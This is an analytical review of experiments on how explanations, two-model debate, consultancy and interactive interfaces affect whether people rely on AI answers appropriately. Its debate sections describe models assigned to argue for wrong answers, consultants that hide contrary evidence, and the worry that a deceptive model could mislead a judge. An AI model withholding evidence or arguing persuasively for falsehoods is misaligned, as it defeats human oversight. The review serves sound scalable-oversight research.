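When R1 was wrong, the odds that people accepted its answer were 1.73 times as high with only the argument in favour as with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.02). The odds were also higher with the trace (1.40 times) and the summary (1.17 times), but not significantly. Adding objections to a post-hoc explanation therefore seems to reduce overreliance, but the experiment gives no evidence that it makes people more accurate than the trace does.

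Even the significant results are fragile. The paper tests fifteen such comparisons, so one or two could be significant by chance. In a plain comparison of percentages, the two-sided group was 7.3 points more accurate than the group that saw only the answer, but the 95% interval runs from −2.6 to +17.0.

The d′ values are just as uncertain, each with a margin of error of about 0.35, even assuming that each person's answers are independent. An experiment of this kind would need roughly 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 between two explanations.

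### If the system were usually right

Half of R1's answers in the experiment were wrong, which favours any explanation that makes people more cautious. Suppose people kept the same acceptance rates with a system that was right 90% of the time. With the trace, their accuracy would be

0.9 × 75.0% + 0.1 × 46.0% = 72.1%

and with arguments for and against it would be

0.9 × 67.7% + 0.1 × 53.1% = 66.2%

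Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would score 90%. These figures are extrapolations, and people might well trust a better system more.

Out of 1,000 answers, people who saw arguments for and against would accept about seven fewer wrong ones than people who saw the trace, but they would reject about 66 more right ones. The two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a question about a drug dose, but it is unlikely for a trivia question.

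### Objections to right answers

Right answers may have been rejected partly because V3 had to find fault even with right answers. In one problem, R1 correctly evaluated an integral as π²/4 − 2. V3's argument for the answer works through the calculation. Its argument against the answer lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, which would lead to another of the four options. It doesn't show that R1 made any of these mistakes.

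A reader who knows calculus can take the weak objection as a good sign, since V3 looked for an error and found none, but other readers may notice only a paragraph of technical doubts.

This suggests that the benefit should depend on what people know. The researchers can check this because they asked people about their familiarity before showing them R1's answer. The table gives the share of correct judgements for each level of familiarity.

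| Shown with R1's answer | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with more time" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Argument for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they might solve the problem did best when they saw arguments for and against the answer, almost 17 points better than with the answer alone. This fits the idea that readers need some knowledge to judge an objection. But the trace and the one-sided argument helped these people nearly as much. People who couldn't solve the problem did slightly better with the trace than with arguments for both sides.

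Among people who said they knew the answer, those shown arguments on both sides did worst. Perhaps some of them gave up a correct view because of the objections. However, the published percentages and totals suggest that this result is based on only 13 judgements, 8 of them correct, which is far too few to support a conclusion.

### Helpful and persuasive

Another advantage of the two-sided explanation was that people were right more often when they found it helpful. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, compared with 35.6% when they didn't, but they were right less often (55.8% compared with 66.7%). With arguments for and against, they were right 64.0% of the time when they found the text helpful and 50.9% when they didn't, and the acceptance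 rates were much closer (59.7% and 50.9%).

So people who read both sides could find the text useful without taking it as a reason to accept the answer, as advocates of contrastive explanations hope. But people chose their own ratings, and a reader who already believes an answer may be more likely to call its explanation helpful.

The ratings are a poor guide to where a text came from. Readers found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding R1's reasoning 83.0% of the time, although a different model wrote it afterwards, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual trace.

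### Explaining what makes the system uncertain

A system could point out only the conflicts that the evidence contains, instead of asking a model to object to every answer. The system would then raise few objections to a right answer with solid evidence. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called CLUE.

A language model reads a claim with two pieces of evidence and gives a probability to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. The method measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of these probabilities:

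u = −Σ P(verdict) × log P(verdict)

The sum runs over the three verdicts. If the model gives one verdict 90% and the others 5% each, u is about 0.39. If it gives each verdict a third, u reaches its maximum of about 1.10.

CLUE then finds the pairs of phrases that the model connects most strongly when it produces a verdict. Both phrases may come from the evidence, or one may come from the claim. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the first model generates an explanation of how the three most important pairs affect its certainty.

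Twelve people ranked these explanations against ones from an ordinary prompt. They put a CLUE explanation first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. This is weak evidence of a preference, because two of the three explanations in each comparison came from versions of CLUE, and random rankings would have put one of them first 67% of the time. The raters also never had to decide whether a verdict was right.

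Warren and colleagues tested that in a larger experiment. They showed 208 online workers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict and a certainty percentage from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model with publicly available weights. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw a CLUE explanation of the model's uncertainty, another saw a rationale for the verdict, and a third saw only the verdict and percentage restated in words. Everyone could open the two pieces of evidence. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

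| Shown with the evidence | Used when right | Used when wrong | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |
| Rationale for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. The small differences follow the same pattern as in the other experiments: people who read about conflicts were slightly less willing to rely on the system, but about as good as the others at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The d′ values are higher than those of R1's readers, but the tasks are too different to compare, because these participants had evidence to read and somebody who asked for more research hadn't necessarily judged the verdict to be wrong.

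*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes the experiment, raises the possibility that the evidence hid a real difference between the explanations. This is plausible because 83% of the group without an explanation opened every piece of evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups. People without an explanation seem to have compensated by reading more, so the explanations may have saved some reading even though they didn't improve decisions.

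The uncertainty explanations were also hard to follow. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it, and the model judged this false with 31% certainty. According to the rationale for the verdict, a meme had cut short a quotation, which originally said that a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy in three years or less. The uncertainty explanation matched the fragment "expended to" with "invested in building" and gave this match as a reason for lower certainty. One participant called some of these explanations "very contradictory and confused". It might help more to tell readers plainly that one source supports the claim and another contradicts it, especially when the sources are too long to read.

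## The view that two models should argue before a human judge

In a static two-sided text, nobody answers the objections, so readers have to judge them for themselves. Supporters of debate would give that job to a second model. One model argues for each answer, the two reply to each other over several rounds, and a person who has followed the exchange decides which model is right.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between models in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They assumed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere, and an opponent only has to find one such conflict and show it to the judge, who can check it without solving the whole question. For example, in the football question where highlights led readers to count two field goals, an opponent could have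 quoted the sentence about the third.

Debate also gives the judge no single recommended answer to accept by default. But the assumption could fail if the honest side overlooks the decisive fact, the argument becomes too complicated to follow, or the judge prefers the better speaker.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advocate, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and takes questions from the judge. The consultant knows as much as a debater but has no opponent. This imitates a worst case in which a chatbot has learned to sound right to people who can't check its claims.

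### One question, two sessions

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a science-fiction story. The question is what an alien ship is mainly concerned with. Both options are delivering its passengers unharmed, one to its masters and the other to bounty hunters.

The argument for the masters uses a quotation from the ship's machine, which begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The argument for the bounty hunters uses the same quotation, on the grounds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters and that, according to a quoted line, the masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers.

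In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the judge take part in the debate. The judge sees the question and both answers but never the story, and starts by giving each answer a probability. The two debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each may use up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the program highlights genuine quotations so that the judge can recognize them. The judge writes a question or comment, updates the probabilities, and either stops or takes a small penalty for another round. In later rounds, the debaters take turns and can attack each other's arguments.

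The judge's score is

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

Suppose a judge of the alien-ship question starts at 50%, asks who the masters are, reads the line about examining the passengers, and stops at 90% after continuing once. The judge scores −0.15 − 0.05 = −0.20 if right and −3.32 − 0.05 = −3.37 if wrong. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1, so an unsure judge does best to report that uncertainty.

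In a consultancy on the same question, the judge hears from only one expert, who might have to defend the bounty hunters. The consultant gets twice as much space per round, so the judge has as much to read as in a debate. The consultant can quote the machine's plea and leave out the line about examination. The judge can still ask who the masters are, but the consultant chooses which passages to quote in reply. If the judge sees no contrary evidence, they can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

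### Two early failures

The first experiments gave the idea little support. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for either the right answer or a wrong one, using one to three quotations. Neither writer saw the other's argument. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers. They could look at the story for 90 seconds, enough time to search for a phrase but not to read it all.

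The workers did best with the story and the quotations but no arguments. On the roughly half of the questions that had the most tempting wrong options, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

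The writers had not responded to each other's arguments, so the team ran another experiment with a second turn, in which ten writers attacked the existing arguments. The alien-ship exchange comes from this experiment. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot. They had five minutes per judgement, again with access to the story, and could also abstain. With the story and quotations, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.5% of the time. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, those figures were 72.2% and 20.7%. When the researchers made abstaining more attractive, the share of wrong choices was almost the same with and without the arguments. None of these differences was significant.

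These results are fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the view, since the arguments were good (raters gave them over seven out of ten on average) and the second turn added the rebuttals that had been missing. But the judges could look things up in the story, so they relied on the debaters less than someone who can't check a system's answer at all would. They also couldn't ask the debaters questions.

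### When the judge can't see the story

Michael and colleagues removed both limits. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. The study used the same kind of story but never showed it to the judge. In the 413 sessions, some judges questioned human experts and others questioned GPT-4.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with models arguing both sides, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words, and a program marked which quotations appeared in the story. The researchers selected 21 of 30 judges for agreeing with one another and explaining their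 choices well. These judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| Who argued | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, although on a separate set of 24 questions. Researchers in both studies estimated the best achievable score at around 90%, because a few questions are ambiguous even to people who have read the story. Debate brought judges close to that limit, and in Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges came this close after seeing an average of 3.5% of the text.

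The advantage of the human debates is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the comparison wasn't fully randomised. Michael and colleagues added consultancy about four months after they started collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time. The advantage was still significant after a correction for differences between judges, but barely (p = 0.049). Khan and colleagues' result is stronger, at p = 0.001 for judges who read finished transcripts and 0.048 for those who took part.

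Debate made no difference with GPT-4 in 2023, apparently because GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, whereas human consultants defending a wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 also debated poorly. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

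This suggests that more capable models should make debate better and consultancy worse. Khan and colleagues tested this prediction with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. As they made the arguments more persuasive, accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies. Human judges also did worse with debates between weaker models. These results are encouraging for supporters of debate, because more persuasive text has mostly been a danger in the other experiments. However, Khan and colleagues point out that developers had trained all of these models to be honest, and a deceptive model might use tactics that these models did not.

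Judges were also overconfident. Michael and colleagues' judges averaged −0.89 points in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. The consultancy average is worse than the score a judge would get by declaring 50% at the start and leaving. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 points of the consultancy loss, so most of it came from judges being sure of a wrong answer.

### How strong is the comparison?

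Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the researchers make the consultant wrong half of the time. Judges of human consultants were right about 60% of the time when the consultant was wrong. For the overall figure to be 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was right, if the two cases were equally common. With a consultant that is right with frequency p, the same judges would reach

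accuracy = p × 88% + (1 − p) × 60%

This equals debate's 84% when p is about 86%. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, consultancy would slightly outperform debate, and accepting every answer would outperform both. The calculation assumes that judges would be just as suspicious of a more reliable consultant, which they probably wouldn't be.

Supporters can fairly reply that they want debate for other cases, such as questions so hard that nobody knows how often the system is right, or a system that has learned to mislead people. High average accuracy on easier questions is weak evidence about either case. But for everyday questions to a reliable system, these experiments don't show that a debate would help people more than a single answer with reasons.

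### Debate without a hidden text

Most questions people ask also lack a story that settles the answer and a program that checks quotations from it. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without verification a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate under these harder conditions in five experiments with 507 people recruited online. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technical topics such as nuclear fusion, mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no private source or quotation checker, and each wrote up to 100 words in each of three rounds. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

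Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements. In this example, the true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market, and the false one was that the government paid for research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Finally, participants read a debate over the two specific statements, or questioned a consultant assigned to one of them, and chose again.

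In the debate about aircraft, one copy of Claude pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other insisted, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A reader who has heard of Concorde can tell immediately who is right, but anyone else has to decide which debater is making things up. The researchers had told the debaters to stay consistent with the general statement on their side, so the one defending the false answer had to deny that such aircraft worked at all instead of making a narrower claim that was easier to defend.

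The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, 68% | 57%, 73% |

The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). People scored below chance before the debate because Carro and colleagues made sure that about half of them held the wrong general belief. Somebody who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will naturally choose the specific statement that fits that belief. Before the debate, people with the wrong general belief scored 20% and those with the right one scored 62%.

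A final score of 57.6% is modest, since guessing between two options gives 50%. With 92 people, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so we can't rule out guessing from this group alone. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered before discussing it with anyone, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. The final figure is clearly better than chance, but the gain is smaller than the 16 points in the main result.

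The changes of mind are better evidence for debate than the final scores. Of the people who started out wrong, 35% switched after a debate, compared with 11% of those who started out right. If the debates had only made people doubt their answers, both groups should have switched at similar rates, as they did with consultancy, where 41% of those who were wrong and 44% of those who were right changed their answers. The consultants were persuasive and left people much more confident, but they were no more likely to correct a wrong answer than to overturn a right one.

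The direct comparison between the two formats is weaker. The debate group finished nine points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also improved by about 19 points more, but it had more room to improve because it began ten points lower, partly because it included more people with the wrong general belief.

### Transfer and voting

Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 50.56% of the time before and 58.43% after. But the questions before and after were different, so part of the rise may only mean that the later ones were easier. The researchers therefore compared the final score with chance and found no significant difference. (The reported p-value of 1.0 is the maximum that a correction for many tests allows.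 It doesn't show that the effect is zero.)

Their main argument for transfer is that people's final score on related questions was almost the same as on the question they had read about. But the data are compatible with transfer and don't establish it, because the margin of error on that difference runs from about −15 to +13 points. The debates could have helped much less with related questions, or even more.

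Voting gave the highest scores. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and took each group's majority answer. These answers were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 45.8% and 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Both gains are significant, but the researchers formed the groups afterwards from people in the other experiments, so the result doesn't independently confirm that debate works.

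Most of the advantage over a single judge is what arithmetic would predict. If three people are each right with probability p, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p² × (1 − p)

With p at 58.6%, the average after reading a debate, this gives 62.8%. Voting strengthens the majority's position, so it helps when a debate has moved most people towards the truth and does harm when most people share a mistake. Discussing the debate in small groups didn't have the same effect. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, and people became more confident.

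### Stronger beliefs and weaker judges

Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics, on which people's beliefs were probably weak. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had already compared debate and consultancy on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. They collected 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, and recruited judges with differing prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues report that people gained more from debate in their own study, but also started from a lower score. The lower starting score could explain the larger gain just as well as weaker beliefs could. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who were less confident beforehand improved by about four points more than the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

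Replacing the human judge with a model doesn't reliably work. Carro and colleagues cite tests by Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), in which debate did not consistently make model judges more accurate than answering the question directly when no text was hidden from them. Debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues' own results with model judges were also mixed. After reading debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

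### Opponents, quotations or questions?

A debate of this kind gives the judge opposing arguments, verified quotations and a chance to ask questions, so any of these could be responsible for the gains.

The judge's questions seem to matter least. Khan and colleagues had some people read finished debates and let others write to the debaters after each round, and the two groups were equally accurate. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges could ask whatever they liked over an average of four rounds, but they still did worse than judges of debates.

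There is more evidence that the quotations help. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the quotations helped and the arguments added nothing. Khan and colleagues found something similar with model judges, which were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

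The amount of quotation can't explain why debate beats consultancy, because Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted more new text per round than their debaters did (402 characters against 362). An opponent changes which passages the judge sees. Khan and colleagues examined the consultancies that judges got wrong and found that in 74% of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debates, judges usually made mistakes because the honest side had chosen its quotations badly.

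It is less clear that the debaters need to answer each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) included a "double consultancy", in which a model judge gets a separate case for each answer and neither consultant responds to the other. On easier questions the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate. On harder questions the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Most of the gain came from having both cases, and the exchange added less than four points. This fits with Parrish and colleagues' finding that judges who had quotations chosen by writers on both sides did no better when they could also read the arguments.

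So an opponent probably helps mainly by showing the judge the evidence for the other answer. Carro and colleagues' results are some evidence that an opponent can do this without certified quotations, at least when the arguments mention facts that a reader may recognise, such as facts about Concorde. But the tests that best separate these causes used models as judges, and people may respond differently. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped people but not most of the model judges.

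A better test would hide the story from human judges and show them all the same verified quotations for each answer. One group would see only the quotations, a second would also read a separate argument for each answer, and a third would also read a full debate. If the first group did as well as the third, a system could show readers the best passages for each answer instead of a 900-word transcript.

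## The view that people should be able to question and explore an explanation

In a debate, the two models choose which points to argue about, but the judge may be worried about something else. People who hold this view would let the reader decide what to look into, because readers of the same answer can have different doubts. One reader of Theta's paragraph about Brazil might wonder whether 213 million is more than two thirds of 430 million, another might suspect that the figures are out of date, and a third might not know which countries count as South America. A fixed text can settle a few such doubts, but one that tried to settle them all would be too long to read.

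Research on explanation in general gives this view some support. *Questioning the AI* (2020) describes an explanation as an answer to a question, usually a why-question, and notes that the questions depend on the user and the context. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) hypothesizes that an explanation becomes more usable as it answers more of the reader's questions, including unspoken ones. But readers can still miss a wrong answer even when they find the explanation very usable.

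Readers can interact with an explanation by questioning the model, answering questions it generates, or stepping through and rearranging reasoning already on the screen. Researchers have mostly tested these methods in separate experiments, and success with one is weak evidence that the others work.

### Questioning an unreliable assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from an unreliable chat assistant, an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters. One group answered 100 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from school to professional level. Another group answered 100 questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. The model had the story, and participants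 could search its text.

People could write whatever they liked to the assistant and could press a reset button to make the model forget the conversation. After using the assistant, they answered another 100 questions without help.

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, reasoning first | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

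People with the assistant were about ten points more accurate than the model at its best and much more accurate than people alone, so they achieved complementary performance on both tasks.

Their notes describe checks that a fixed rationale would not allow. On MMLU, some asked the model for individual facts and definitions before asking the whole question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, pressed reset between questions, and looked for contradictions. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched for it in the text. The model usually accepted corrections. This was useful when the person had found a real mistake, but the model also accepted people's misunderstandings.

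Conversation made people more confident as well. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. When participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong on 19% of MMLU questions and 12% of QuALITY questions. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw people accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

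The experiment can't show that questioning is better than reading, because nobody in it saw a fixed answer with a rationale. The model may have helped just by supplying facts, which a good paragraph could also have done. The assistant also didn't start by recommending an answer, so the experiment gives no rates of overreliance or underreliance to compare with those from other experiments.

The groups were also tiny, with five participants per task. The researchers excluded the best participant from each because that person did far better alone than the others and better than the model. The remaining eight saw the right answer after every question, which a person checking a real system would not. But this feedback doesn't seem to have taught them much, since their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

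### Conversations with a stronger model

Three years later, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) ran a much larger test with 396 MMLU questions and 650 online workers, who earned a fixed payment plus ten cents for each right answer. Some talked to GPT-4o and others to Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. The table shows the results for GPT-4o when people could use it from the start.

| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Together |
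|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% |

In maths and physics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone and significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Only on the moral scenarios did the pair score higher than both, and that difference could be due to chance. The advantage that Bowman and colleagues found over the model had therefore largely disappeared, at least in these subjects. (GPT-4o wrote its replies freely here. When it had to respond with a single letter, its score in high-school maths fell to about 50%.)

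People paired with Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone in maths and physics. On the moral scenarios, the pairs scored 72%, above Llama's 49% but below the 79% that people scored without help.

Another group answered each question alone before talking to the chatbot. They then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This is a real benefit, but the experiment again had no group that saw a fixed reply. The model's answer to the full question would also often have helped people more than the conversation did.

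Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, on its own, had got right in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. People had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem needed. Another copy of GPT-4o sorted the conversations, so the percentages are approximate.

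Some of these failures came from the study's design. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to imitate someone with a question in mind, so people had to put the problem into their own words. A reader who questions an explanation of an answer doesn't face this difficulty, because the system already has the original question.

Some people also reached the right answer on questions that the models nearly always got wrong by themselves. In almost half of these cases, the model had given them the answer during the conversation. In about 10%, the model first gave a wrong or unclear answer and improved as the conversation went on. These cases are the study's best evidence that follow-up questions can be worth asking, but they are a small part of the whole.

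When a model gives a wrong answer, the same model responds to questions about it and may produce further arguments for that answer. In the consultancy experiments, judges could ask as many questions as they liked but often still failed to get the decisive passage.

### When the system asks the questions

A system can also turn its explanation into a question. Theta could have asked whether 213 million is more than two thirds of 430 million, instead of telling the reader that it is a significant majority. The reader would then have to make the comparison themselves rather than read the result in a rationale.

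Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with 204 people who judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. The researchers compared questions with no feedback and with ordinary explanations from a system that was always right. People recognised logically flawed statements significantly more often with the questions than with either alternative. The MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, also reports that the questions made people want to check the information in other sources.

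Strikingly, questions did better than explanations that were always correct. The comparison is also cleaner than most in this area, because the method turns the information behind the system's verdict into a question instead of adding new information. But participants judged arguments rather than deciding whether to accept an answer, and because the system was never wrong, the study can't show whether its questions would help people catch its mistakes. To ask about the two thirds, Theta would have needed some way to detect where its own reasoning was weak. A system that couldn't do this might ask whether Brazil is the largest country in South America, and the reader would answer yes and feel reassured.

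People might also have spotted more flawed statements just by becoming more suspicious. Microsoft's design guidance *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique as a possible way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users. Danry and Maes, two of the original researchers, have since written in *Augmenting Intuition* (2026) that prompts to reflect are effective but take effort and interrupt people's work. They would rather improve the quick, intuitive judgements that people make most of the time.

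### Stepping through a reasoning trace

The most direct evidence for interactive explanations comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2026), in which Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues gave 125 American university students worked solutions to school maths problems. One problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom with ten six-inch tiles along its width and 20 along its length. The right answer is 50, and a solution that only multiplied 60 by 120 would be wrong because it didn't convert inches into feet.

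Each student saw ten solutions, of which nine contained a planted error and one was correct. The errors were of nine kinds, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit. Students said whether the solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. They had no time limit, and each saw only one of four displays:

- **Static trace:** the problem, the steps in plain text and the final answer.
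- **Interactive text:** the steps one at a time, with buttons to move forwards and back.
- **Interactive program:** the steps as lines of simplified computer code, with playback controls and a panel that tracks each quantity.
- **Interactive graph:** the quantities as boxes, joined by lines that stand for the operations.

All three interactive displays also put the problem beside the solution, summarised its key numbers, and gave each quantity its own colour throughout.

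| | Judged correctly | Wrong step located | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static trace | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Each interactive display did significantly better than the static trace on both measures of accuracy. The interactive displays did not differ significantly from one another in how many solutions people judged correctly, and none of the differences in time between pairs of displays was significant. (Zhou and colleagues print the same overall test result for judgements, locations and times, probably by mistake, so the comparisons between pairs of displays are a better guide.)

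The scores in the first column are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who pressed "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups, so the displays could have raised scores just by making students more suspicious. Each student saw only one correct solution, so each group judged about 31 correct solutions, far too few to measure how well students could tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix so that everyone would see every kind of error without getting tired.

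The second column is stronger evidence. The solutions had four to seven steps, so someone who guessed would identify the step containing the error only 14 to 25% of the time. Students with the graph located it 85.2% of the time and students with the static trace 66.1%, which general suspicion can't explain.

The problems were easy for these students, who could check each step by redoing the calculation using only the information on the screen. But checking an answer about a patron saint or a football match can require outside knowledge, and buttons that move through the reasoning can't supply a fact that it leaves out.

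### A graph of the argument

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested graphs on two kinds of puzzle and got very different results. Their system turns a rationale into a graph of the argument. Each box holds a shortened statement, and lines show which statements support or count against others. Readers can open and close branches, and can hover over a box to see its full text.

One verbal puzzle was to work out when somebody could have gone to the park, given what they were doing at other times of the day. The map lists these times, then rules out the hours they cover until one gap remains. In the visual puzzles, people had to continue a pattern of shapes.

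The 204 online participants each worked on one kind of puzzle and saw rationales as either graphs or text. GPT-5.4 made both versions from the same argument, and the text had headings and bullet points, so the baseline was not unfairly dense. People answered 15 questions without help, read a rationale for each and then answered again. Five of the 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer.

On the verbal puzzles, overreliance was 14.4 percentage points lower with graphs than with text, and the share of errors that people corrected was 12.7 points higher. Overreliance fell by 19.9 points on the hard questions, but the graphs made no difference on the easy ones.

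Some of that fall in overreliance probably came from people being more cautious. Four of the ten hard rationales were for wrong answers, so a 19.9-point drop in overreliance should by itself have raised the share of appropriate decisions by 0.4 × 19.9, or about 8 points. It rose by only 5.7 points (p = 0.064), which implies that people also rejected about four more of every hundred right answers.

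On the visual puzzles, the graph made people worse at checking answers. They rejected 18.6 percentage points more of the right answers and corrected 23.3 points fewer of the errors, and the pattern was the same on easy and hard questions. Wang and colleagues think that a map of statements suits verbal reasoning, whereas people checking a visual pattern need an explanation that points to the picture. Their check of the rationales suggests another reason. In the verbal puzzles, rationales for wrong answers mostly drew a false conclusion from true statements, and the graph makes that step visible as a line between two boxes. In the visual puzzles, the statements often misdescribed the shapes, and the graph presents false statements in the same way as true ones.

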